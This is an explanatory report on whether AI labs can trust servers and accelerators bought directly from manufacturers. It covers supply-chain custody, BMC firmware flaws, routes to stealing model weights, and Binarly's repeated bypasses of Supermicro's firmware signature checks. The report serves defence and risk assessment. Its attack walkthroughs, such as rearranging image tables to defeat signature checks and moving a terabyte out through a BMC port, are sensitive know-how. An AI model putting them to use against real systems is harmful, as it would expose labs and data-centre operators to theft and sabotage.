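# Can AI labs trust the servers and accelerators they buy directly from manufacturers?

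## What does a lab buy when it buys servers directly, and who handles them first?

An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, that trains and runs large AI models. The models run on servers, which are computers without screens, stacked in cabinets called racks. These servers contain accelerators, chips built for AI computation, of which Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Labs have mostly rented servers from hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that design much of their own server hardware and keep it in their own buildings. A lab that rents has little reason to ask who made the motherboard, because the cloud company chose the factory and is responsible for finding anything wrong with the board.

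Some labs now buy racks directly from an original equipment manufacturer (OEM), a company like Dell or Supermicro that sells servers under its own name; from a contract manufacturer like Foxconn or Quanta, which builds servers for others; or from a chip supplier. No cloud company has first looked into the provenance of these machines, meaning who made them, who handled them and where they have been. The lab also has to judge their integrity, meaning whether the hardware and its built-in software are as the maker intended.

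### What is in the rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a typical current rack. It holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) in 18 compute trays, plus nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs. Almost everything in it runs firmware, which is software that is stored on a component and runs before or beneath the operating system. Eclypsium, a firmware security vendor, points out that one AI server can carry components from dozens of suppliers, each with its own firmware.

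The CPU board has startup code, usually of a type called UEFI, that starts the hardware and then loads the operating system. The accelerator board has separate boot code for the GPUs. Network cards, storage controllers, and the units that supply the rack's power and pump its coolant all contain small processors that run their own programs. The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets staff monitor the temperature, cut the power or reinstall software from another building. It runs even when the server is off. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), 70% of the world's BMC chips come from one Taiwanese company, ASPEED.

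*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranks firmware attacks among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. Malicious firmware has high privileges and remains after someone wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system.

The usual protection combines hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and for a good formula nobody knows how to build a second file with the same one. To sign firmware, the maker computes its hash and processes it with a secret key. A device that holds the matching public key can then confirm that someone with the secret key signed these exact bytes. The check doesn't show whether the code is any good, and it works only if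 the device actually performs it and holds the right public key.

### From wafer to data hall

A chip's designers are the first people who could alter it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, Google owns the architecture of the TPUs that Anthropic is now taking in bulk, Broadcom turns it into a layout that a factory can make and supplies the packaging, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates the silicon. A modern chip's earliest boot code usually sits in read-only memory, as part of the circuit pattern. Designers write this code, foundry staff print it, and nobody can rewrite it later. Tampering at this stage means changing the design files or the masks (the stencils for the circuit), which takes rare skill and inside access.

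A packaging plant then mounts the finished silicon beside stacks of memory and tests the result. Around this stage, the maker typically burns tiny fuses that fix the chip's identity, the keys it will accept and whether its debugging ports stay open. The people who run that equipment could, in principle, influence which firmware the chip later accepts as legitimate. For an attacker, that is nearly as useful as changing the chip's read-only code, which they cannot do at this stage.

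Board assembly comes next, usually at a contract manufacturer, whose machines solder the packaged chips and many small parts onto circuit boards. From here on, much of the firmware is rewritable. The BMC's code and the CPU's startup code are stored in flash memory chips, which the factory either loads with the OEM's image or buys already loaded. Line workers, parts distributors and the engineers who maintain the programming station all have some access, and a flash chip's contents don't affect how it looks.

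During server assembly, technicians fit the boards into a chassis with memory, drives, network cards and power supplies, update the firmware to the version on the order, and run tests. Where this happens has changed quickly. *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the trade advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, reports that China's share of US data-centre computing imports fell from over 40% to single digits in five years. Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam took its place, and Taiwanese contract manufacturers paid for much of the new capacity.

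The servers then go to rack integration, where workers install them in the cabinet, connect switches, power and coolant lines, and run the assembled rack under load to find faults. An OEM may do this itself or leave it to a contract manufacturer. Of all the stages before delivery, this one probably lets an attacker reach the most servers with the least effort, because the integrator's test network can connect to every BMC in the rack, and one script could rewrite the firmware in all of them.

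The rack then spends days or weeks, switched off, in the custody of freight forwarders, warehouse staff, customs officers and drivers. Anyone with a few unobserved hours and a clip that fits over a flash chip could change its firmware during that time. Intercepting equipment in transit, altering it and sending it on is called interdiction. Paperwork is weak protection, since smugglers have used false documents to move restricted AI servers to China.

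At the data centre, installers connect the rack's BMCs to a management network, separate from the one that carries the AI work. Guo and Tomlinson note that a BMC can alter startup settings, apply firmware updates and control how the server boots, so whoever runs the management network can legitimately change most of the firmware in the building. That operator may not be the lab. Glenn Lockwood's notes on Anthropic's new sites tentatively list Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, as deploying and operating the accelerators. Anthropic's share prospectus seems to confirm this, since it names a Fluidstack company as a provider of data-centre development and operations.

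People continue to handle the hardware after installation. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the scale of a new AI data centre, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Someone takes each failed part away, and a replacement comes in from the same supply chain, often as a loose card that never went through the rack's factory tests.

A hyperscaler's servers pass through similar factories and travel on similar lorries, but a hyperscaler that specified its own board has a much better idea of what should be on it.

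### Genuine, unaltered, sound

A buyer has to answer three questions about a machine that arrives by this route, and evidence that answers one often doesn't help with another.

A server or accelerator is genuine if it is the product on the label, comes from the company on the invoice, and has the parts on the order. A used accelerator that a dealer has relabelled as new is not genuine, even if the dealer wasn't trying to spy on anyone.

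A server can come off Supermicro's own production line with every serial number correct and still have been altered. Its flash memory could have been rewritten, and it might also contain a hardware implant, a component that someone secretly added or substituted to gain access. Signatures can help show whether a server has been altered, but only for the firmware they cover.

Genuine equipment that nobody has tampered with can still have many design flaws. Guo and Tomlinson list flaws that researchers have found in BMCs, including leaked credentials and remote interfaces that give an attacker full control. Manufacturers sign flawed firmware the same way they sign good firmware, so even a perfect signature check would accept both. Manufacturing faults can also make genuine, untampered chips unreliable. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips escape factory tests, and that some then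 return wrong answers to arithmetic without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption.

### Buying, leasing and renting

"Buying servers directly" covers several arrangements, which differ in who may open the machines. An owner can take a server apart, rewrite its firmware or grind down a chip to look inside. A lessee uses a particular machine for a fixed term, but it often belongs to a financing company whose lenders count it as collateral and might object to a chip being destroyed. A tenant who rents capacity generally never touches the hardware, and the owner decides what firmware it runs.

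xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest case of a buyer. In June 2024 Musk wrote on X that Dell was assembling half of the racks for the supercomputer that xAI was building, and Supermicro the other half. That machine, in Memphis, Tennessee, is called Colossus. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now has computing capacity to let. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts up to $120.5 billion of it, through 2029, in deals that Anthropic signed between May and October 2026. The GPUs belong to SpaceX, so for this part of its computing Anthropic depends on whatever SpaceX checked when it took delivery. The arrangement may not last its full term: Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, an investor newsletter, reads the updated prospectus as letting either side leave on 90 days' notice, with the first notice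 possible from January 2027.

Anthropic, by contrast, does not own its TPU racks, which come through Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the first big deal. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion in loans to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction. It buys more than a gigawatt of racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. By August 2026 the first racks were being installed, and the lenders expected to release the money in about 16 stages as more arrived, with about $24 billion released by summer 2027.

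The buildings have another set of owners. Epoch AI identifies five sites, backed by $15.2 billion of debt, where project companies own the data centres, Fluidstack rents them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. A single Anthropic rack may therefore have a designer (Google), a supplier (Broadcom), an owner with few or no engineers, a landlord, an operator and a user. The contract for such a rack has to specify who inspects it on arrival and whose parts list they check it against.

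Anthropic has much more on order. In April it announced that it had signed for multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026), about 3.5 gigawatts according to Tom's Hardware, on condition that its business keeps performing. Its autumn prospectus shows a $125.2 billion commitment for a five-year TPU lease. Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards infrastructure, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story of October 2026. Broadcom is therefore Anthropic's supplier, lessor and lender. Anthropic disclosed that this creates potential conflicts of interest over price and supply, but the same dependence could also make it awkward to reject a suspicious delivery.

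Anthropic calls the approach Anthropic Direct, and describes it as leasing chips directly and hosting them in dedicated facilities that others operate for it. The first such site opened in 2026. Little of this is purchase. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares two figures from the prospectus. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and at the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Anthropic expects its capital spending to grow, but for now "direct" means that the lab gets its servers without going through a cloud company, even though it may not own them.

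Inference start-ups, smaller firms that run finished AI models for paying customers, used to lease all their capacity from cloud companies and resell it. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some are now buying chips too, because they can't find enough capacity to lease. These buyers have the least help, whereas Anthropic at least contracts with Google and Broadcom, whose engineers it can turn to.

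These labs are all buying in a hurry. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it is available and says demand has consistently exceeded supply. Guo and Tomlinson describe the wider market for AI hardware as high-volume, concentrated and poorly secured, and attribute this to intense demand. A lab that has waited a year for a rack will be reluctant to return it without a strong reason.

### What an attacker would want

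The obvious target is the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file and enough accelerators can run the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), values the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that the files run to terabytes, which helps the defender because nobody can memorise them and they are hard to move out unnoticed. A thief with a tampered server in place still has to get the data out, and IAPS lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as possible routes.

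Sabotage does not require such an exit. Harris and Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, toured a hyperscaler's data centre with former special-forces operators, one of whom told them that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. The brothers value the facility at $2 billion, and they redacted the method of attack. The low cost of such a strike somewhat weakens the case for worrying about sabotage through servers in particular, because an attacker who can close a site that cheaply has less need to spend years infiltrating a factory.

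Tampered hardware would be better suited to subtler sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers flipped bits in a GPU's memory and badly degraded a model's accuracy. Defective chips already produce silent errors, so a lab might well mistake deliberate errors for ordinary defects.

The remaining aim is lasting access, through a foothold that survives reinstallation and can be used later. A compromised BMC would provide one, and NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, warns that such a foothold can be difficult or even impossible to detect. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that a compromise among the management systems can cascade across a cluster. Lasting access seems to fit a supply-chain attack best, because it keeps both theft and sabotage possible. Someone who tampers with a board at the factory can hardly know which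 model it will be running a year later, or whether that model will be worth stealing.

### The warnings about Chinese parts

Gladstone AI, IAPS and Anthropic have all warned about dependence on parts made in China. Their warnings cover different equipment and rest on very different evidence, though people tend to cite them together.

Harris and Harris give the strongest warning. They write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and that unsecured supply chains could leave "CCP trojan horses" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) deep inside American data centres. They interviewed over 100 specialists, and a former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mineral extraction to final installation. No lab comes near that standard. They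 also think that screening hardware on arrival is inadequate against an attacker who controls major parts of the chain.

It is hard to judge how reliable this is, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and the passages on how the tampering would work are blacked out. There may be good reasons for this, but readers can't check the claims. The brothers link to a CBN News story for the statement that back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese transformers. They also write that "we should expect" ASPEED, the Taiwanese company that makes most BMC chips, to be a target already. That is a reasonable inference from its market share, but they cite no incident.

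They did hear of two real attacks, which Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In one, thieves took intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. In the other, a different attacker targeted a component whose loss would have shut a similar site for months. Perrigo names neither company, and nothing in the account indicates that anyone had tampered with hardware before delivery. OpenAI told Perrigo that the brothers' separate criticisms of lab security appeared outdated.

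IAPS is more measured. It lists tampering before installation among the neglected techniques and calls Chinese-made hardware "especially risky", but allows that products from elsewhere may be susceptible too. The work draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It documents that Chinese state hackers have broken into critical American networks and stayed hidden for months or years. Those intrusions show skill and patience, but the further step from them to altered hardware rests on expert judgement.

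The narrowest warning is in Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025), a paper mostly about permits and power lines, and it concerns electrical equipment, not servers. The paper mentions "backdoors" (the quotation marks are Anthropic's) that people have "periodically identified" in energy components produced in China. It cites a Reuters report on undocumented communication devices in Chinese inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Anthropic proposes cybersecurity requirements for imported energy products such as substations.

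The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* cited Anthropic but broadened the claim from energy components to Chinese products "in the AI supply chain", which a reader could easily take to include the computers. The article's own finding is better supported, because US customs data show that Colossus had imported about 2,000 tons of Chinese transformers. Techstrong.it reports that US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 by October 2025.

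The dependence on Chinese electrical equipment is well documented, and the press has reported suspicious devices in some of it. Much less has been made public about servers and accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson name specific attacks on the software supply chain, such as the malicious package that hit the machine-learning framework PyTorch in December 2022. They also warn that nation-states target servers and accelerators to install backdoors, but they cite no case. The best-known public allegation, a 2018 report of spy chips on Supermicro boards, remains disputed.

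The import figures for servers can understate how much of the hardware comes from China. A server assembled in Mexico counts as Mexican, even if its power supply, fans, connectors and circuit boards came from China.

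## What can an attacker do from a server's management controller?

A BMC has its own processor, memory and flash chip. It usually runs its own copy of Linux and keeps its own list of user accounts. It also has a separate power line, so it stops only when someone cuts the mains power. HD Moore, head of the security company runZero, explains in the slides for his conference talk *Lights Out* (Moore (2026)) that the BMC starts as soon as someone plugs the server in and answers the network before anyone presses the power button.

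On some boards, the BMC has its own network port, which connects to the management network. On others, it shares the server's ordinary port, so a firewall rule written for the server can also expose the BMC. The same chip supports both arrangements and a command can switch between them, so a buyer who has plugged in two cables can't assume that the traffic stays separate.

Two protocols carry the commands. The older one, IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), reached its current version in 2004. Its successor, Redfish, runs over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol websites use, and nearly all major server makers support it, according to Eclypsium. Many BMCs offer both. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the two interfaces often share one set of accounts, so a password leaked through IPMI also works on Redfish.

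The BMC also connects directly to the host, the main part of the server, where the AI work runs. It can appear to the host as a keyboard, a screen and a USB drive. The host can send commands to the BMC over this internal link, generally without a password. On OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC firmware, Moore found that any program with full rights on the host can create a BMC administrator account.

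### What control of it permits

An attacker with an administrator's login to the management controller can restart the server, watch its screen and type at its console. They can also change its startup settings and firmware, or attach a disk image over the network and start the server from it, which lets them run an operating system of their choice on the lab's hardware. The makers provide all of these functions intentionally, so an attacker who has the login doesn't need to exploit any further flaw.

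Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the host's disk doesn't remove such an intruder, because the BMC's code is on its own flash chip. Updating the BMC's firmware may also fail, because the BMC normally installs the update itself and reports its own version afterwards. *iLOBleed*, malicious code that the security firm Amnpardaz found in HPE servers' BMCs in 2021, simulated the upgrade to stay in place, and could wipe the server's disks on command. In 2018, *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* described a similar backdoor that survived firmware updates and kept working with the server off.

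Signature checks are meant to block altered firmware, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to bypass Supermicro's. The most reliable way to remove such firmware is for a technician to rewrite the flash chip with external equipment, which is slow in a building with thousands of servers.

### From the BMC to the weights

A BMC doesn't hold the model's weights, so a thief has to use it to reach the host. The crudest way is to restart the server into another operating system and read the disks. Disk encryption stops this if the key is stored elsewhere and sent only to a server that has started correctly. Encryption protects much less if the server unlocks its own disk for whatever software starts. The restart also interrupts the server's job, which somebody should notice, but it may not attract much attention in a data centre where hardware fails every day.

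Reading the memory of a running server would be quieter, because the host's operating system can't see such reads. Researchers did this in 2019 from the BMCs of HPE and Dell machines, and recovered NotPetya's encryption keys from an HPE server that the malware had locked. The IOMMU, which limits the memory that each attached device may touch, can block these reads if the lab has configured it properly. Moore found this route harder on Supermicro boards, especially recent ones. Stealing a running model's weights this way would also be harder, because they are mostly in the GPUs' own memory, and the 2019 work read only the host's.

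An attacker's best chance is probably to alter the software that the server starts with, then wait for the lab to load the model as usual. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the lab itself decrypts the weights. The defence is to encrypt data while the processors are using it and to withhold the key from a server that has changed. Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026), which promotes Eclypsium's products, recommends releasing keys only after attestation, in which a device signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. For one of Nvidia's protected modes, this defence requires H100 or H200 GPUs and a CPU with its own memory protection. It would detect a compromised BMC only if the attestation covers whatever the attacker changed.

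If the management network has no route to the internet, the attacker must take the files out over the main network, which the lab monitors more closely. The BMC's port is slow, but at one gigabit per second, a common speed for such ports, it can still transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours.

No one has publicly reported a theft of model weights through a BMC. The evidence that such a theft is possible comes from researchers' attacks on BMCs in general and from a few real intrusions against targets with no obvious connection to AI.

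### What researchers have found in the firmware

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in a single BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), a supplier whose code many server makers use. NVIDIA's in-house attack team found them by reverse-engineering a device image without source code, and wrote nine working exploits. Moore dates the research to 2023, and AMI has since issued patches, so the findings do not describe AMI's current firmware.

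Several of the flaws exposed credentials. Tiny differences in response time revealed which usernames existed, and the firmware stored its encrypted passwords next to their decryption keys. A more serious flaw let an attacker with no account run code on the BMC by overflowing a fixed area of memory during login. The AMI firmware lacked the defences against this type of error that are standard in modern systems, and the team wrote that exploiting the flaw "was not difficult".

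From the BMC, the researchers then entered the host's operating system without a host password and found its disk unencrypted. Secure Boot, which is meant to let a server start only software with an accepted signature, was off on this machine. NVIDIA says an attacker could have turned it off through the BMC anyway, unless a password protected the startup settings. The researchers also found a way to write directly to the chip that stores those settings, and confirmed in a test that this could disable Secure Boot. A settings password would probably do little to prevent this.

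Another AMI flaw has been used in real attacks. CVE-2024-54085 (CVE numbers are the standard public labels for vulnerabilities) affects MegaRAC, AMI's BMC product, and lets a remote attacker skip the login. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* gives its severity as 10.0, the top of the scale. On 25 June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, reportedly the first BMC flaw listed there. CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't name victims, so it is unclear how widely attackers used this one or what they wanted.

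Moore's own project, which he presented in August 2026, was much broader. His team gathered 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and spent a month analyzing them with large language models, using 38 billion tokens (the units of text these models process). The team tested promising leads in emulators and, for a few products, on nine physical servers. It confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors and rated nine of them critical and 14 high. Dell had 12 findings, Supermicro nine and HPE eight. These counts are a poor way to judge which brand is safest, because they also reflect how much of each vendor's firmware the team managed to open. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* also lists Lenovo and Huawei among the affected makers.

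Most of the 123 findings require a valid login, but four chains of flaws in three vendors' firmware give an attacker administrator rights without one. According to Moore, his team could often take over the BMC but had more trouble replacing its firmware or breaking into the host's memory ("firmware is tough, host more-so"). That is mildly reassuring about persistence, though an attacker with administrator rights can still reach the host through the ordinary console and startup features.

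runZero held back most of the details in August to give vendors time to prepare fixes. In September it disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI, which todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, a company blog post with the same title as Moore's talk, describes as allowing attackers to bypass the login and raise their privileges.

### Exposed and isolated controllers

An attacker generally has to reach the BMC to do any of this, and many BMCs are reachable from the public internet. In July 2026 the data-centre security company Lava counted 36,872 that offered IPMI there. Plumb reports that 24,650 of them gave out password hashes to callers who had not logged in. An attacker can test guesses against a hash on their own computer without being locked out. Lava saw leaks only from the 24,650, although headlines attributed the flaw to all 36,000.

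The flaw, CVE-2013-4786, was published in 2013 and has lasted because it is part of the IPMI 2.0 specification. Any BMC that follows the specification has it, so the real fix is to turn IPMI off. A long random password helps in the meantime, but factory passwords may not be good enough. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026) reports that Lava could recover the unique factory passwords of modern Supermicro and HPE hardware in an hour or less. HPE also prints the password on a tab on the server, where anyone who handles the machine on its way to the buyer can read it. Moore found 694 HPE servers at 84 organisations still using their factory passwords. Nearly all of these servers were an older model.

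Moore's team scanned the internet as well, and compared the results with a sample of devices inside company networks.

| | Public internet | Inside company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices that answered | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Gave out a password hash | 18.6% | 47.4% |
| Open without a password, through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open without a password, with runZero's new flaws included | 22.9% | 29.2% |

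The internet scan found 23,288 devices leaking hashes, close to Lava's figure, which makes both counts more believable. The scan's percentages are somewhat too low because about a fifth of the devices were decoys set up to attract attackers. Counting only the 82,455 real BMCs would raise the share leaking hashes to about 28%, still far below the rate inside companies. Moore attributes part of the difference to survivor bias, presumably because the weakest BMCs on the internet have already been attacked or taken offline. TechRadar gives slightly different totals from the same research, with 86,000 exposed BMCs, 54% of which had at least one of the flaws.

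A competent AI lab keeps its BMCs off the internet, so these scans are weak evidence of how many labs are exposed. They suggest that owners who rely on an internal network tend to neglect the devices on it. Isolating BMCs stops outsiders from trying the login but doesn't fix flaws in the firmware. SecurityBrief UK reports that Lava recommends isolation, along with changing factory passwords.

Attackers can also get onto an isolated network without starting from the internet. An attacker who has taken over one host can use its internal link to take over that server's BMC, and may then be able to attack other BMCs from there. Some companies that rent out whole servers disable this link for that reason. Attackers can also use the software that prepares servers for use, because it must be able to command the BMCs. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in one such program, Ironic,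 that let a malicious user with permission to set up a server send commands to that server's BMC.

The attack route most relevant to buying hardware is through a component. A BMC regularly queries the network cards, power supplies and GPUs in its server and processes their replies. Moore points out that nothing on this connection verifies which device is replying, and that the code that reads the replies has overflow errors. He gives a counterfeit part and a second-hand riser card as examples of where an attack could start. Isolating the management network would not stop an attack from a tampered replacement card.

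### Why changing brand may not help

Buyers can learn little from a server's brand about who wrote its firmware. AMI supplies its MegaRAC firmware to server makers, who adapt it and ship it under their own names. When Eclypsium reported an earlier set of MegaRAC flaws in December 2022, runZero listed AMD, Asus, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo, Nvidia and Quanta among the companies with the firmware in their products. A buyer who switched from Lenovo to Gigabyte because of those flaws could have received the same code again.

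Fixes reach buyers by the same route. AMI repairs its version, each server maker merges the repair into its own and tests it, and the buyer takes machines out of service to install it. For CVE-2024-54085, BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* reports that HPE had a patch for one of its systems by 20 March 2025, while Lenovo's patch came on 17 April. During such a gap, the flaw is public and some customers have no fix.

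Dell's servers were not affected by that flaw because they use Dell's own controller, iDRAC, so changing brand does sometimes avoid a problem. But iDRAC had as many findings in Moore's study as any other product line, and Moore lists Dell, Supermicro and Nvidia among the companies now building on OpenBMC. He also found the same check missing from three separate vendors' code. The teams apparently made this mistake independently, so the same flaw can appear even in firmware that was developed separately.

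The startup code on the main processor has the same problem on a larger scale. Most makers build this code, called UEFI firmware, from an open-source project named EDK II. On 22 October 2026 its maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-97631, a faulty calculation in the part that lets a server load its operating system over the network, and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the error dates from April 2008, and Google's AI models found it in May and Anthropic's found it independently in September.

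An attacker needs no password, but must be able to reach the machine during the short period when it is starting from the network. They can reliably crash it, but to run their own code they must also know which firmware build it has. Google's researchers ran their own code this way in a lab and started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was still on. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, plays down the danger to home and ordinary office users, who rarely start a computer from the network. Large data centres often do, because it is a convenient way to set up servers in bulk, and an AI lab that has just received several hundred racks is likely to be doing the same.

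In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same networking package after what they called a "cursory inspection". SecurityWeek reported at the time that AMI, Insyde, Phoenix, Microsoft and Arm all used it. The package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. A fix for the 2026 flaw exists, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that it could take months to reach machines in use, because each vendor has to issue new firmware for each model.

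Another case from 2026 shows how hard it can be for a buyer to tell which server brands have related firmware. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, records a flaw in AMI's UEFI product that affects Gigabyte. Cisco told the centre that its servers had "a variation" of the problem.

### Mistakes and tampering

There is no sign that anyone planted the flaws described here. They look like ordinary programming errors, some of them careless. In Dell's newest controller, for example, Moore found a fallback encryption key labelled as a temporary secret, with a note to remove it before release.

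A buyer should respond differently to accidental flaws and tampering. An accidental flaw is in every copy of the firmware, and anyone who discovers it can use it. Comparing the firmware with the maker's official copy won't reveal the flaw because both contain it. The remedy is to install the patch or switch off the affected feature. Tampering may affect only a few machines and serve only one attacker. A comparison with the official copy can expose it, provided that the firmware isn't read through the compromised BMC itself. An ordinary update may leave the altered firmware in place, as happened with *iLOBleed*.

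An insider at a firmware supplier could write a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake, and the company would then sign it and ship it to all its customers. Moore found that a Huawei BMC product has a built-in key that gives full administrator rights and keeps working after a password reset. The key is probably a design error, but it has the same effect as a backdoor, and an outsider reading the code has no good way to tell whether it was deliberate.

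BMCs have so many accidental flaws that elaborate tampering seems less necessary, since someone who can reach a flawed BMC doesn't need to bribe a factory worker. The flaws also make tampering in transit easier, because a person alone with a server for an hour could plug into its management port and might never have to open the case.

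## Does signed firmware keep altered code off a server?

Researchers have bypassed the signature checks on BMC firmware from several server makers. In the best-documented case, Supermicro's first two rounds of fixes failed before a third appeared to work.

Most of the detail comes from Binarly, which sells firmware analysis and promotes its product in the same posts. Supermicro confirmed the flaws Binarly reported, so there is little reason to doubt that they were real.

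### How a BMC checks an update

An administrator uploads a firmware file, called an image, through the BMC's management interface. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, divides Supermicro's check into three steps, whose details vary between products:

1. The BMC reads a public key from its own flash chip, where the key is part of the firmware already running. It takes the signature from the uploaded image.
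2. The BMC reads a table in the image that gives the position and size of each region, such as the bootloader (the first code to run) and the kernel (the core of the operating system). It joins the signed regions end to end and computes one hash of the result.
3. The BMC uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. If it does, the BMC installs the image.

The weakness was in the second step. The table came with the image, so whoever made the image could choose which bytes the BMC would hash, without breaking the cryptography.

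Suppose that an image has four slots, and that the maker has filled three and left the last one empty. An attacker could rearrange it like this:

| | Genuine image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | Bootloader | Bootloader |
| Slot 2 | Kernel | Attacker's kernel |
| Slot 3 | Programs | Programs |
| Slot 4 | Empty | Genuine kernel |
| Table of signed slots | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 3 |

The BMC hashes the same bytes in the same order for the original and altered images, so the manufacturer's signature is valid for both. After installing the altered image, the BMC boots from slot 2 as usual and runs the attacker's kernel.

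On the first board that Binarly studied, the signature also covered the table, which should have made the table impossible to change. Binarly also moved the genuine table into spare space, where the BMC hashed it with everything else. Binarly then put its own table earlier in the image, and the BMC used the first table it found.

### Three rounds of fixes

NVIDIA's researchers found the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. Supermicro's fix limited where regions could start and which could count as signed, so an attacker could no longer move genuine code into any gap they chose.

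But the BMC still used the first table it found, and the table didn't have to list every region. Binarly made a table with a single entry, which had a permitted name and position and was long enough to hold all the genuine content end to end. The hash matched, and the space where the real bootloader belonged was free for other code. This bypass is tracked as CVE-2025-7937.

Binarly also examined a newer board, the X13SEM-F, whose BMC reads a different kind of table, stored at a fixed position. The BMC treated every region in that table as signed without checking that the entries were sensible, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-6198. Binarly replaced 512 bytes of the kernel, moved the original bytes to an empty part of the image and changed the table to match. Supermicro disclosed both flaws in September 2025 and attributed them to fake tables in the unsigned part of the image.

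The September fixes required the table to be in its proper position and to contain an entry covering that position, probably so that the BMC would hash the table it was using. But the entry could be a single byte long, which left the rest of the table outside the hash. On the older board, the entry didn't even have to count as signed, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) found that Supermicro had removed the checks it added in January.

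Binarly got altered code onto both boards again. According to its report *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, Binarly told Supermicro about the newer board's flaw on 16 October, about three weeks after publishing the previous pair of flaws. The new flaws are CVE-2025-12006, for the older type of table, and CVE-2025-12007, for the newer type.

The first two rounds of patches failed because they restricted what a table could look like without ensuring that the BMC hashed all the code it would later run. The January 2026 patches address this more directly. On the older board, the BMC must now use the same table that it hashes, at its full size, and the other regions must be in approved positions. On the X13SEM-F, a region can start only at the beginning of the image or at the signature. The BMC therefore hashes one long stretch from the beginning, so an attacker can't skip or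 rearrange the important parts.

Ivanov concluded that the update check was now fixed and that the new rules would block any other attack based on moving regions. His judgement is somewhat credible because Binarly had defeated both earlier fixes and would have had good reason to publish a third bypass. But he reviewed the code for only two boards, and Supermicro's January advisory lists about 120 boards and modules. One of them, the H13DSG-OM, is a board for AMD's MI300X accelerators, so the problem affected hardware that AI companies buy.

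### Old firmware and old keys

A maker's signature on a flawed version of its firmware remains valid after the maker releases a better one. In a downgrade attack, someone installs the old, genuine version and exploits its known flaws. The usual defence is for the device to record the lowest version it will accept and refuse anything older.

Supermicro lists this protection, called anti-rollback, among the features of its recent server families, but notes that some features may not apply to every product. Binarly still downgraded the firmware on the X13SEM-F in 2025. Even after the September fix, the board accepted a firmware version vulnerable to CVE-2025-6198, so an attacker could have undone the fix without finding a new flaw.

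The January 2026 patches stop these downgrades, though apparently as a side effect. The BMC rejects older images because their regions are in positions that the new check doesn't allow. A later release that permitted more positions could allow some old images to be installed again.

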